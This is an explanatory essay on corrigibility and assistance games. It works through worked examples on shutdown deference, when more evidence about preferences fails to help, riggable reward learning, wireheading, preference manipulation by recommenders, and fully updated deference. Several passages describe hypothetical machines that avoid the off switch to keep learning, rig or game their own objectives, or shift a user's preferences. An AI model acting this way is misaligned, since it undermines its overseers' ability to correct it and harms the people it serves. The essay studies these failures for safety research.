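*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a separate objective. The robot has five objectives, in order of priority: waiting for the person's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task. It maximises a weighted sum of these, and the weights fall so steeply that success at the task can never make up for failing to wait.

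A simplified version with only the first and last objectives shows how this works. Suppose waiting scores 1 and anything else scores −1, with a weight of 61, and the task is worth between −60 and 60, with a weight of 1. Waiting then scores at least 61 − 60 = 1 in total, while acting scores at most −61 + 60 = −1. So the robot will wait regardless of what it believes about the task or how often the person makes mistakes.

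So a car built this way would leave the decision to the toddler. Nayebi proves that deference and benefit are logically independent, since a robot can always defer and still do harm, or never defer and do good. To guarantee that the person doesn't lose on average, Nayebi assumes that the person stops the robot whenever stopping seems better given what they know, and that switching it off isn't harmful on average. A toddler doesn't meet the first condition, and switching off a car on a busy motorway may not meet the second.

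An assistant that always waited would also get only 1 in the file-deletion example, when 1.75 was possible. But Nayebi's version of the game lets the assistant send messages, and if it truthfully reported which code it had, the result would be worth 2.

In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues also rank obeying a shutdown instruction above everything else. They argue that a fixed bonus for obeying wouldn't be enough. If the bonus were 100 and each task worth 30, obeying would outweigh three unfinished tasks but not four. They think strict priority is practical for shutdown because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects. A vaguer rule is harder to rank first. For example, a robot that put "do not kill" first might refuse to drive, because every journey carries a small risk of a fatal accident.

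If Carey's sign error occurred in an ordered robot's task objective, the robot would propose bad actions but still wait for permission, but if it occurred in the deference objective, the robot would avoid waiting. Nayebi proves that small errors in learned objectives cause only a small probability of failure, but this proof doesn't cover a reversed sign because that isn't a small error.

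## When does more evidence about preferences fail to help?

In the off-switch game, Robbie gains by asking Harriet about the hotel because free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Good's proof of this theorem assumes a decision-maker who maximises expected utility, has exact probabilities and is certain to update them correctly. Neth argues that real machines may not fit this description, and that they could then rationally avoid learning what people want. The theorem also assumes that gathering evidence changes only the decision-maker's beliefs, which is hard to guarantee when a machine can influence the person it is learning from.

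### Extra weight on bad outcomes

Many people are more cautious than expected utility theory allows. The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome. It then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome and r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

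*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) describes a lottery in which someone with such an attitude prefers not to learn more about her ticket. The same numbers can describe a choice of restaurant. Suppose Harriet's usual restaurant is worth 10, and a new one has equally good food but live jazz. The new restaurant is worth 10 if she doesn't care about music (89% likely), 20 if she loves jazz (10%), and 0 if she can't stand it (1%). If Robbie uses r(p) = p², the new restaurant is worth 0.99² × 10 + 0.1² × 10 = 9.901, so Robbie should book the usual one.

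Now suppose Robbie can first ask whether she cares about music. If she says no, the restaurants are equally good. If she says yes, there is a 10 in 11 chance that she loves jazz. The new restaurant is then worth (10/11)² × 20, or about 16.5, and Robbie will book it. Asking therefore leads to the same results, with the same probabilities, as booking the new restaurant without asking. Robbie values those results at 9.901, so it should book the usual restaurant and not ask.

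An expected-utility maximiser would value the new restaurant at 10.9 and book it whatever Harriet said, so asking her would do no harm. Buchak explains the difference by arguing that evidence can mislead. Harriet might care about music because she hates jazz, and a cautious robot weights that possibility by more than its probability.

Asking would also be safe if Robbie could commit to booking the usual restaurant whatever she said. It refuses to ask only because it expects to abandon that plan after hearing her answer.

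A designer could avoid the problem by building only expected-utility maximisers. Neth replies that this would be a loss, because many people are cautious in this way and might want their assistants to be cautious on their behalf.

### Probabilities that aren't exact

In most countries a nod means yes, but in Bulgaria it can mean no. Suppose a host thinks there is exactly a 50% chance that a guest from abroad wants the window open. Opening it is worth 3 if he does and −1 if he doesn't, for an average of 1, so she should open it. If she asks him first and he nods, but she has no idea which convention he follows, the probability that he wants it open could now be anything from 0 to 100%.

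If she judges each option by the lowest expected value it might have, opening the window is now worth −1, so she leaves it shut. A shake of the head would have had the same effect, so asking lowers the value of her decision from 1 to 0. Statisticians call this widening of the probabilities "dilation".

As with the restaurant, the host could avoid the loss by planning ahead. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) proves that free information never has negative value under this worst-case rule if the decision-maker chooses a complete plan beforehand and is allowed to choose one that ignores the information. The host could plan to open the window whatever the guest does, which is still worth 1. But if she had to let his answer determine her choice, the most she could guarantee would be −0.5. For instance, opening the window only if he nods is worth 1.5 if a nod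 means yes and −0.5 if it means no. In Iskandar's example, a similar restriction lowers the guaranteed value from 0 to −0.5.

In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) find that Good's theorem fails under the plausible decision theories for people with imprecise beliefs. They prefer theories that only allow such people to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to.

### Doubts about one's own reasoning

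An expected-utility maximiser with exact probabilities can also have reason to refuse evidence if it is unsure how it will react. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives an example with bets on a coin, adapted here to a holiday booking. Harriet is equally likely to prefer the sea or the mountains, and a remark about her last holiday should make Robbie two-thirds sure which she prefers. A refundable booking gains 1 if Robbie chooses the right place and loses 1 otherwise. A non-refundable booking gains 2 if the place is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. Robbie can also book nothing, which has a value of 0.

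Without the remark, Robbie can't do better than 0. After the remark, the refundable booking is worth ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓ and the non-refundable one is worth ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 10 = −2. If Robbie is certain to update correctly, hearing the remark is therefore worth ⅓.

But Robbie might suspect that it will overreact and become more than 90% sure of Harriet's preference. It would then make the non-refundable booking, which is worth −2 by its present reckoning. (Neth uses exactly 90%, but at that level the two bets are equally good.) If the probability of overreacting is ε, hearing the remark is worth

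⅓(1 − ε) − 2ε,

which is negative if ε is above 1/7, or about 14%. Robbie should then avoid hearing the remark, even if it would in fact have updated correctly.

Neth gives two reasons why an advanced machine would have such doubts. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so machines will have to approximate it. Any physical system can also malfunction. People have similar doubts about themselves. A teacher may mark essays without looking at the names because she expects that she would otherwise give too much weight to a student's earlier grades.

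A small doubt will rarely matter, and in this example it has to exceed one in seven. But Neth points out that any doubt above zero is enough to justify refusing evidence in some decision. A designer therefore can't guarantee that the machine will always choose to learn.

### Biased evidence and evidence that others can see

Even a machine that is certain to update correctly may be better off without some evidence. Good's proof assumes that the possible pieces of evidence don't overlap, so that exactly one can arrive. Das argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that rational inquiries can be biased in a way that makes free information harmful.

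Overlapping evidence can have this effect. Suppose Harriet is equally likely to prefer weak, medium or strong tea, and Robbie looks at what she left in her cup. In the poor light, Robbie can tell weak tea from strong but can't tell medium from either. If the tea is weak, Robbie learns only that it isn't strong, and if it's strong, only that it isn't weak. If it's medium, Robbie learns nothing and doesn't register that it has learned nothing.

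Making a pot of medium tea is worth 3 if she likes medium and −2 otherwise. Before looking in the cup, Robbie gives medium a probability of ⅓, so making the pot is worth −⅓ on average and Robbie should make none. If looking rules out weak or strong, the probability of medium rises to 50%, and making the pot seems to be worth ½. But Robbie can rule one out only when she doesn't like medium tea, so looking leads it to make the wrong tea two thirds of the time, for an average loss of 4/3. After looking, the probability Robbie gives to medium averages 4/9, but Good's proof requires it to average ⅓, the same as before.

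Evidence can also do harm because other people react to it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that Good's theorem assumes the decision-maker's actions don't affect the state of the world, an assumption that often fails in games. Suppose the ice-cream seller watches the durian customer taste her spoonful and charges $90 more if she smiles. She then gains only 8 if she likes durian, so her expected gain from tasting first is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, compared with 8 from ordering durian without tasting it.

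### Misread answers

Neth's other main objection applies even if every assumption of Good's theorem holds. Suppose Robbie thinks a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Harriet, with every value equally likely. The value has a 90% chance of being positive, with an average of 45, and a 10% chance of being negative, with an average of −5. Booking at once is therefore worth 40 on average. If Harriet always answers correctly and Robbie always hears her correctly, deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 on average.

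Now suppose Robbie hears the wrong answer with probability ε. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This is less than 40 if ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, so a slightly unreliable microphone would be enough to make Robbie book without asking.

With the original range of −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 and deferring is worth 18 − 26ε, where ε is the chance that Robbie mishears Harriet's answer. Deferring is therefore better only if ε is below about 31%. The same limit applies if Harriet misspeaks, because the effect on the result is the same. With a range of −1 to 99, deferring becomes worse if Robbie mishears more than about one answer in 9,800.

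These results don't contradict Good's theorem, because deferring to an answer isn't the same as learning from it. A robot that defers has to do what it hears. If Robbie mishears 2% of answers in the −10 to 90 case, deferring is worth about 39.7. Suppose instead that Robbie could hear the answer and then decide for itself. It would hear "no" 116 times in every 1,000 answers, and 18 of those would be misheard approvals. Booking after a "no" would still be worth about 2.8 on average, so Robbie would book anyway. Listening would neither help nor harm Harriet, because Robbie would ignore her refusals.

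Asking again is an easy way to correct accidental errors. If Robbie gives up the booking only when it hears "no" twice, and the two errors are independent, deferring is worth about 40.46 and Robbie should ask. But Neth notes that people also lie about their preferences, even to themselves. If Harriet is lying, asking again helps much less, because she will probably repeat her first answer.

The risk is greatest if Robbie's prior is wrong. Suppose it believes the range is −10 to 90 when it is really −40 to 60, and it mishears 2% of answers. It will book without asking, which is worth 10, even though asking would be worth about 17.5. Neth argues that this undermines a main purpose of the off-switch game. Making the robot uncertain was supposed to protect people from a badly specified objective, but designers now have to specify a suitable prior, which may be just as hard.

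*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* also finds that deference is very sensitive to the assumptions, but suggests that a machine that nearly always defers may still avoid the worst catastrophes. Neth is less reassured, because misleading signals are common and a single failure to defer could be irreversible. One example, from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot might go ahead without asking if it was confident that people would accept this and slightly unsure that it would understand their answer.

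### Choosing what to learn

Robbie's evidence has so far been unreliable at times, but Robbie hasn't tried to influence it. An agent that can choose whom to ask may be able to choose its own objective. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if that is the goal, but becoming a doctor is harder and earns only 1 if that is the goal. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will earn more by asking the mother, and so can choose the easier goal while appearing to learn it.

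Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. Let h be a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and R_h the average of the reward functions it might have learned by the end. The process is unriggable if the sum

Σ_h P(h | π) R_h

is the same for every policy π, and if this also holds from any point partway through. The agent then can't shift what it expects to learn. In the child's case, the sum is the banker's reward function for one policy and the doctor's for the other.

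A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent only finds out what those facts are. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree and are equally likely to favour either career, because the answer is already settled whichever parent the child asks.

If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The child has a 50% chance of each goal whichever parent they ask. But when the parents disagree, the goal depends on which parent the child asks, so no earlier fact can have settled it.

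The main theorem shows that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because correctly updated probabilities average back to the prior whatever the agent does. It also shows that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward after every history, so both lead to the same best behaviour. But the counterpart can be strange. For the child with independent parents, it includes a goal that neither parent would ever suggest, equal to 1½ times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

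An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and the program earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to earn the point if its opponent wins instead. Whether or not it switches, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a White win and a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a Black win, so the process is unriggable. But the program earns more points on average by switching, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

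A riggable process can also lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss under every goal in order to get an easier goal. If asking the mother reduces the reward for either career by 1, the child should still ask her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 1. A second theorem states that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would produce a guaranteed loss of this kind.

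Armstrong and colleagues also tested the example on a small grid, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the simulated agent had this information. But until it asked a parent, its learning rule gave each career a probability of 50%. The agent avoided both parents and went straight to the banker's money, which had an apparent value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

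One proposal is to base the goal on what would have happened without the agent's interference. If a user tells a machine to pursue the goal she will write down in an hour, the machine can write down an easy goal itself. If she instead tells it to pursue the goal she would have written had the machine been switched off, nothing the machine writes will change that goal. The machine still has to work out what she would have written, and its designers have to define that precisely.

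They also warn that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. Russell's proposal, in which machines learn preferences at run time, avoids this only if designers correctly specify in advance how people's words and actions relate to what they want. An ideal assistant in an assistance game treats what people say as evidence of a preference that already exists, so its learning process is uninfluenceable, whereas the child's is riggable because the parent's answer creates the goal.

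### Wireheading

A robot that wedges down its owner's "good" button is wireheading, which means maximising the reward signal instead of doing what the signal is meant to reward. Russell replies that a machine gains nothing by tampering with the signal if it treats the signal as evidence of its owner's preferences. Good's theorem supports this reply, because it implies that a machine can't expect to make better decisions by spoiling its evidence.

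The reply depends on the machine knowing when its evidence is corrupt. *CIRL wireheading*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how an assistant that wants the truth can still end up in the same position as one that doesn't. Suppose Harriet can't get into the cellar, so nothing she does upstairs reveals whether she wants Robbie down there. When Robbie goes down, she calls "come up", but an echo makes it sound like "stay there". Robbie assumes it hears correctly unless it has evidence otherwise, so each call makes it more confident that it should stay.

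One option in the post is to make the robot wait for evidence from several sources before it trusts what it has learned about a place. This helps somewhat, but a similar problem can arise if all the sources are wrong in the same way.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study agents that use the reward signal to learn a utility function, much as Russell recommends. Treating the reward as evidence is only part of how they remove the incentive to wirehead. They also restrict which actions the agent may take.

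### Preferences that change under the machine's influence

A machine could also change what the person wants. Russell's answer is to have it serve her original preferences. But the usual assistance game assumes that her preferences are fixed, so a machine that manipulated her might treat the change as part of those fixed preferences.

*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* describes this problem. Suppose an evening of reading is worth 5 to Harriet, and Robbie could get her hooked on a computer game that would then be worth 20 a night to her. Robbie might conclude that she has always had a compound preference, for reading if it leaves her alone and for the game if it gets her hooked. Although Robbie would formally only be learning a fixed fact about her, in practice it would be choosing her preference, and it would choose the game because the game is worth more.

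The result also depends on the scale Robbie uses for the values that apply once Harriet is hooked. If Robbie divided them all by five, the game would be worth only 4 and Robbie would leave her alone. As with the cakes, Harriet's behaviour can't show which scale is right.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that preferences are fixed. In its version of a Markov decision process, the machine's actions can change the person's reward function as well as the state of the world.

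In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want this at first, so the first step scores −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later step then scores +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that adds up his reactions over ten steps gets −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 from influencing him. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive.

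Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, as Russell's answer suggests. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one and win him back if he began to have doubts.

Serving a person's original preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A machine that serves his original wish would encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him even as he rated every day −10.

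Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a machine in this position and find a flaw in each.

| What the machine maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's rating of each moment at the time | The machine gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's final rating of everything that happened | Earlier objections to the influence count for nothing |
| The rating by the person's original preferences | It can lock those preferences in, or make the person miserable later |
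| The rating by the preferences the person would have had without the machine | It gives up on helping the person improve on those preferences |
| The person's rating at the time, without altering how their preferences develop | Often the machine can only do nothing |
| The person's rating of the next step only | It still rewards clickbait, and the machine is less capable |
| The rating by one privileged set of preferences | Somebody has to decide which set is right |
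| An outcome at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might have | Sometimes only inaction qualifies |

We can't tell from the numbers in Bob's example whether the influence is good or bad. The same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and many people would approve of the influence in that case. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may sometimes depend on facts that the formal model leaves out.

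*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying the preferences people express doesn't show whether a system respects those people or has shaped what they want. On the other side of the dilemma, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system that ties people closely to their past preferences will serve them worse and worse as society changes.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective will solve the problem, but they are cautiously optimistic about building acceptable assistants. People often manage to help friends whose wishes are changing, even without a theory of whose wishes should count.

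## What should be done about uncertainty that no evidence can resolve?

Suppose Robbie watches Harriet choose between tea and coffee every morning for years, and she has tea on 80% of mornings. She may prefer tea and make a mistake on the other 20%, or she may prefer coffee and make a mistake on 80%. Both explanations predict the same choices, so watching her for longer won't help Robbie decide between them. If Robbie started out 90% sure that she usually picks the drink she prefers, with no idea which drink that was, it will end up 90% sure that she prefers tea, and more watching can't make it surer.

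### Preferences and mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A pair (p, R) fits the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π.

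Every reward function is compatible with the person's policy π under some planner, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function, even if the robot knows what the person would do in every situation.

For example, all of these explanations fit a chess player who usually loses:

| What she wants | How she turns that into moves |
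|---|---|
| To win | Badly |
| To lose | Badly, and always toward the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing | She makes the same moves whatever she wants |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | She picks the move with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | She picks the move with the lowest immediate reward |

A robot that believed a person wanted to lose would help her lose. Choosing a compromise policy can't eliminate the risk of such mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss. If one of two doors is good and the other bad, and the robot can't tell which, choosing by coin toss halves the largest expected loss, but no policy can reduce it further.

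When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits is enough to compute the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The explanations in the last three rows of the table need only that program and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. Changing "wants to win" to "wants to lose" adds only two minus signs. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

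They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than these. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

### How far modest assumptions help

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

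If Robbie assumes that Harriet picks her preferred drink more often than not, it will become almost certain that she prefers tea. But the same assumption fails for a smoker who wants to quit and gives in to 95% of her cravings, because Robbie would conclude that she is happy to smoke. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. This works if the modelled biases include the one the person has.

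A machine might also look at how a person reaches her decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is stronger. She may want to win his money and be relying on her cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be relying on his confident manner. Both explanations fit her call, but her reasoning would differ, since she would start from the cards only if she wanted the money. To use this evidence, an observer must already know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

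### What more varied observation can settle

Some uncertainty about preferences remains even if the person never makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh divide it into two kinds. The first comes from seeing someone in too few situations. If Harriet always walks home through the park, she may like the park, or it may just be the shortest way. If a shorter street opened, Robbie could find out by seeing which way she goes. In principle, seeing her best choices under every possible layout of the world would remove this kind of uncertainty.

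The second kind of uncertainty remains even then. It concerns the arbitrary zero and unit of a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call this unproblematic, which is true for a robot that has settled on one reward function but not for one that averages several, as the cake example showed.

Other differences are harmless in both cases. Suppose one reward function ignores a café, and another is otherwise the same but adds 9 for entering it, subtracts 1 for each further step inside and subtracts 10 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, these additions and subtractions cancel, however long the visit. If Harriet enters and leaves at the next step, for instance, the total is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If she stays for ever, the discounted subtractions add up to 9, so the total is again 0. No choice she makes could show which reward function is hers, but Robbie doesn't need to know, because both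 rank all policies the same way.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, Robbie deferred to Harriet because her decision gave it information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objects that this reason to defer disappears once a machine has learned all it expects to learn. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, sets out the argument.

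Suppose Robbie is painting Harriet's house. It believes she wants the walls blue, green or red, and it starts with blue. Harriet runs for the off switch, so Robbie rules out blue and considers green and red equally likely. Painting the walls the right colour is worth 100, and painting them the wrong colour is worth 0. If Robbie switches itself off, Harriet will paint the walls herself, less neatly, which is worth 60.

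| What Robbie does next | Expected value by its own reckoning |
|---|---|
| Paint every wall green | 50 |
| Paint half the walls green and half red | 50 |
| Switch off and leave the painting to Harriet | 60 |
| Stay on, find out the colour, then paint | 100 |

Without the last option, Robbie should let her switch it off, even though it paints better than she does. If ten colours were left instead of two, guessing would be worth only 10, which would strengthen the case for switching off. But the last option is the best one however many colours there are. Robbie should avoid the switch, find out that she likes green and paint the house green.

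Harriet was in fact running to save her old wallpaper. Robbie's prior gave no probability to her wanting to keep it, so Robbie could learn her favourite colour perfectly and still do something she hated.

Robbie can resist being switched off before it finishes learning. If finding out the colour takes a week, and that delay reduces a value of 100 by 5%, staying on is worth 95 today. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine that can predict which objective it will end up with should behave from the start as if it already had that objective.

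A designer could try to prevent this by making Robbie believe that it can't learn the colour, but that would also remove its reason to switch off. Robbie had that reason only because it expected Harriet to choose the right colour, and if her choices depend on what she wants, Robbie can learn from them. To believe that it can't learn, Robbie would have to believe that her choices don't depend on what she wants, and then it would have no reason to leave the painting to her. Any uncertainty that no observation could reduce would average out, and Robbie would act on a fixed objective, as Russell's claim about unresolvable uncertainty implies.

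### Russell's replies

In a short exchange with Yudkowsky included in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Russell mainly replies that the machine in the argument is certain of something false, which could happen only if its prior excluded the truth. If Robbie had given the wallpaper even a 1% chance, it could have asked "Green or red?", heard "Neither!" and put down the brush. A machine with a good prior would stop asking only when the answers no longer mattered.

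Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops learning when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which may happen before the machine is certain. He expects that, for any learning rule people now know how to write down, the average objective at that point would be far from what people value. The blog's author says the crux is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing would correct.

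Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports Yudkowsky because it shows that a machine can have such a model even if its list of preferences includes the right one. If Robbie were certain that Harriet usually picks the drink she likes less, each cup of tea she chose would make it more confident that she wanted coffee. Her protests would also strengthen this mistaken belief if Robbie interpreted them the same way.

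Russell also replies that "stay on and keep observing" is an action that Harriet may not want. Robbie might be blocking the door or using scarce electricity. Unless Robbie is certain that observing is harmless, it has the usual reason to let her veto that too. This reply works for a machine that is still unsure about the effects of staying on, but Robbie was certain that staying on would lead to a better-painted house.

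A game with several rounds can create the same incentive even with a correct model. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a robot that can propose one of two actions in each of 100 rounds. If the person responds to the first proposal by telling the robot to switch off, the robot learns that this action is bad. The other might still be good, so the robot should do nothing for a round and then propose it. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", removes this incentive. If she says "off" when she could have said "wait", the robot can infer that its other action isn't worth proposing either.

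Russell adds that a small error in the final objective might not matter, because people who got 99.9% of what they could have had would probably still be much better off than without the machine. But "small" here refers to the effect on people, and a small mistake in the objective can have a large effect. Hadfield-Menell gives general conditions, involving shared resources, under which optimising any fixed but incomplete description of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses. For example, a robot that knows everything Harriet wants except that she values her savings might spend them all on small improvements to the house.

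Russell and Yudkowsky agree that a rule for learning preferences should be much simpler than a full list of them. Russell compares it to writing down a method for finding square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky objects that nobody would need to stop a machine with a perfect rule, but a machine with a flawed rule would resist correction. Uncertainty about the objective then gives no extra protection against errors in the rule.

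Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* asks for a machine that treats its whole formula for learning preferences as possibly wrong, in a way that isn't just "one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". It is hard to say what this would mean. Arbital's other article compares it to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man in Damascus that he will die whether he stays or flees to Aleppo. Similarly, the machine would have to believe that any conclusion it reached about its objective would be wrong, except that it should shut down. Nayebi's separate, higher-priority objective of deference and Carey's small, verified shutdown module are more practical proposals, and neither relies on uncertainty.

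### Three rules for the uncertainty that remains

Suppose Robbie has learned all it can and is still only 90% sure what Harriet wants. A safe plan is worth 3 to her under either possible objective. A risky plan is worth 10 under the likelier one and −50 under the other.

| Rule | Safe plan | Risky plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 3 | 4 | risky |
| Highest average over the worst tenth of cases | 3 | −50 | safe |
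| Smallest maximum regret | 7 | 53 | safe |

The average for the risky plan is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This is what an expected-utility maximiser should use.

To apply the second rule, Robbie ranks the cases from worst to best and averages the worst 10% by probability. Economists call the result conditional value at risk. The 10% cutoff is arbitrary. With a 20% cutoff, half the cases counted are bad and half are good, so the risky plan scores −20. The risky plan scores higher than the safe plan only if Robbie counts at least the worst 86% of cases.

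A plan's regret is how much less it is worth than the best available plan under the same objective. If the likely objective is true, the safe plan is worth 7 less than the risky one. If the unlikely objective is true, the risky plan is worth 53 less than the safe one. Minimax regret means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

Minimax regret does not use probabilities, so it would still favour the safe plan if the chance of harm were one in a million. Its choice between two plans can also change when a third is added. Suppose Robbie had a reckless plan worth 70 under the likely objective and −1,000 under the other. None of the three rules would select it, but it would raise the safe plan's largest regret to 67 and the risky plan's to 60, so minimax regret would switch to the risky plan.

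### Treating a written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) uses a cautious rule for a robot whose designer has written an incomplete reward function. In the paper's example, an engineer wants her robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with only grass and dirt, so she doesn't think to mention lava. A robot that took her reward function literally might drive through lava.

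Rob should instead ask what Alice might have wanted, given that she wrote this reward function for these maps. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass, with weights w. Let φ be the list of features Rob would produce on the training maps by following Alice's written reward function. The model assumes that the probability of her writing it is proportional to

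exp(β w·φ),

where w·φ is how good the resulting behaviour would truly be and β is how skilled she is at writing reward functions. Dividing by the total for all the reward functions she might have written turns these numbers into probabilities, and Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over w.

The training maps contain no lava, so the lava feature is zero whatever reward function Alice writes. Her reward function therefore gives Rob no evidence about the weight on lava, and Rob's probabilities for that weight stay the same as in the prior. Alice could resolve this uncertainty with one sentence, but Rob can't resolve it on its own once it starts driving.

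Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that maximising the average reward would ignore this uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut across lava saves time worth 2 points, and crossing the lava itself is equally likely to be worth −5, 0 or 5. The lava's average value is 0, so a robot that used the average would value the shortcut at 2 and take it. Their robot samples possible weights from the posterior and plans for the worst of them, so it values the shortcut at 2 − 5 = −3 and goes round.

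A worst-case rule needs a reference point, because the zero of each reward function is arbitrary. Suppose we add 100 to every value under the unlikely objective in the earlier table. Harriet's preferences stay the same, but the safe plan is now worth 3 or 103 and the risky plan 10 or 50. The averages are 13 and 14, so averaging still favours the risky plan, and regret doesn't change. But the average of the worst tenth is now 3 for the safe plan and 10 for the risky one, so the worst-case rule switches to the risky plan. It gave a sensible answer before only because we had assumed the safe plan was worth the same under both objectives.

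Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points, including staying at the start. The typical behaviour that the written reward function produced in training worked best. Taking the worst case separately at each step also worked better than taking it once for the whole route, because no single sampled set of weights then had to be the worst for every type of ground.

They tested the method on simulated maps that were 5% lava. In the simplest versions, the robot had a sensor for each type of ground, and it avoided lava far more reliably than a robot that took the reward literally. It also avoided lava when two sensors that had always given matching readings in training gave different ones there, by heading for a target that both detected. In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava well if Alice's reward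 used those numbers directly, but did worse if a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target. In that case, the robot had to find weights on the raw numbers that matched behaviour based on the labels, and also work out how uncertain those weights were.

The robot also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it will be better to use the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

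### Asking until the regret is small

Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use minimax regret both to choose a policy and to choose questions. Their program starts with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. Write f for the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state, so that r·f is the policy's value under reward function r. Its maximum regret is

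max_r max_g (r·g − r·f),

where r runs over all reward functions within the bounds and g over all policies. If the result is 2, no other policy can be better by more than 2, whichever of those reward functions is true. A prior can't provide this guarantee.

They prefer minimax regret to the more common rule of maximising the worst-case value. Suppose a bold plan is worth 10 under one objective and −21 under another, while a timid plan is worth 3 and −20. The worst-case rule picks the timid plan, giving up 7 under the first objective to gain 1 under the second. The largest regret is 1 for the bold plan and 7 for the timid one, so minimax regret picks the bold plan.

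The program asks questions such as "Is this reward at least 5?", and each answer halves the gap between the reward's upper and lower bounds. It asks mostly about rewards that have wide bounds and come up often, either under its current policy or under the policy against which its regret would be greatest.

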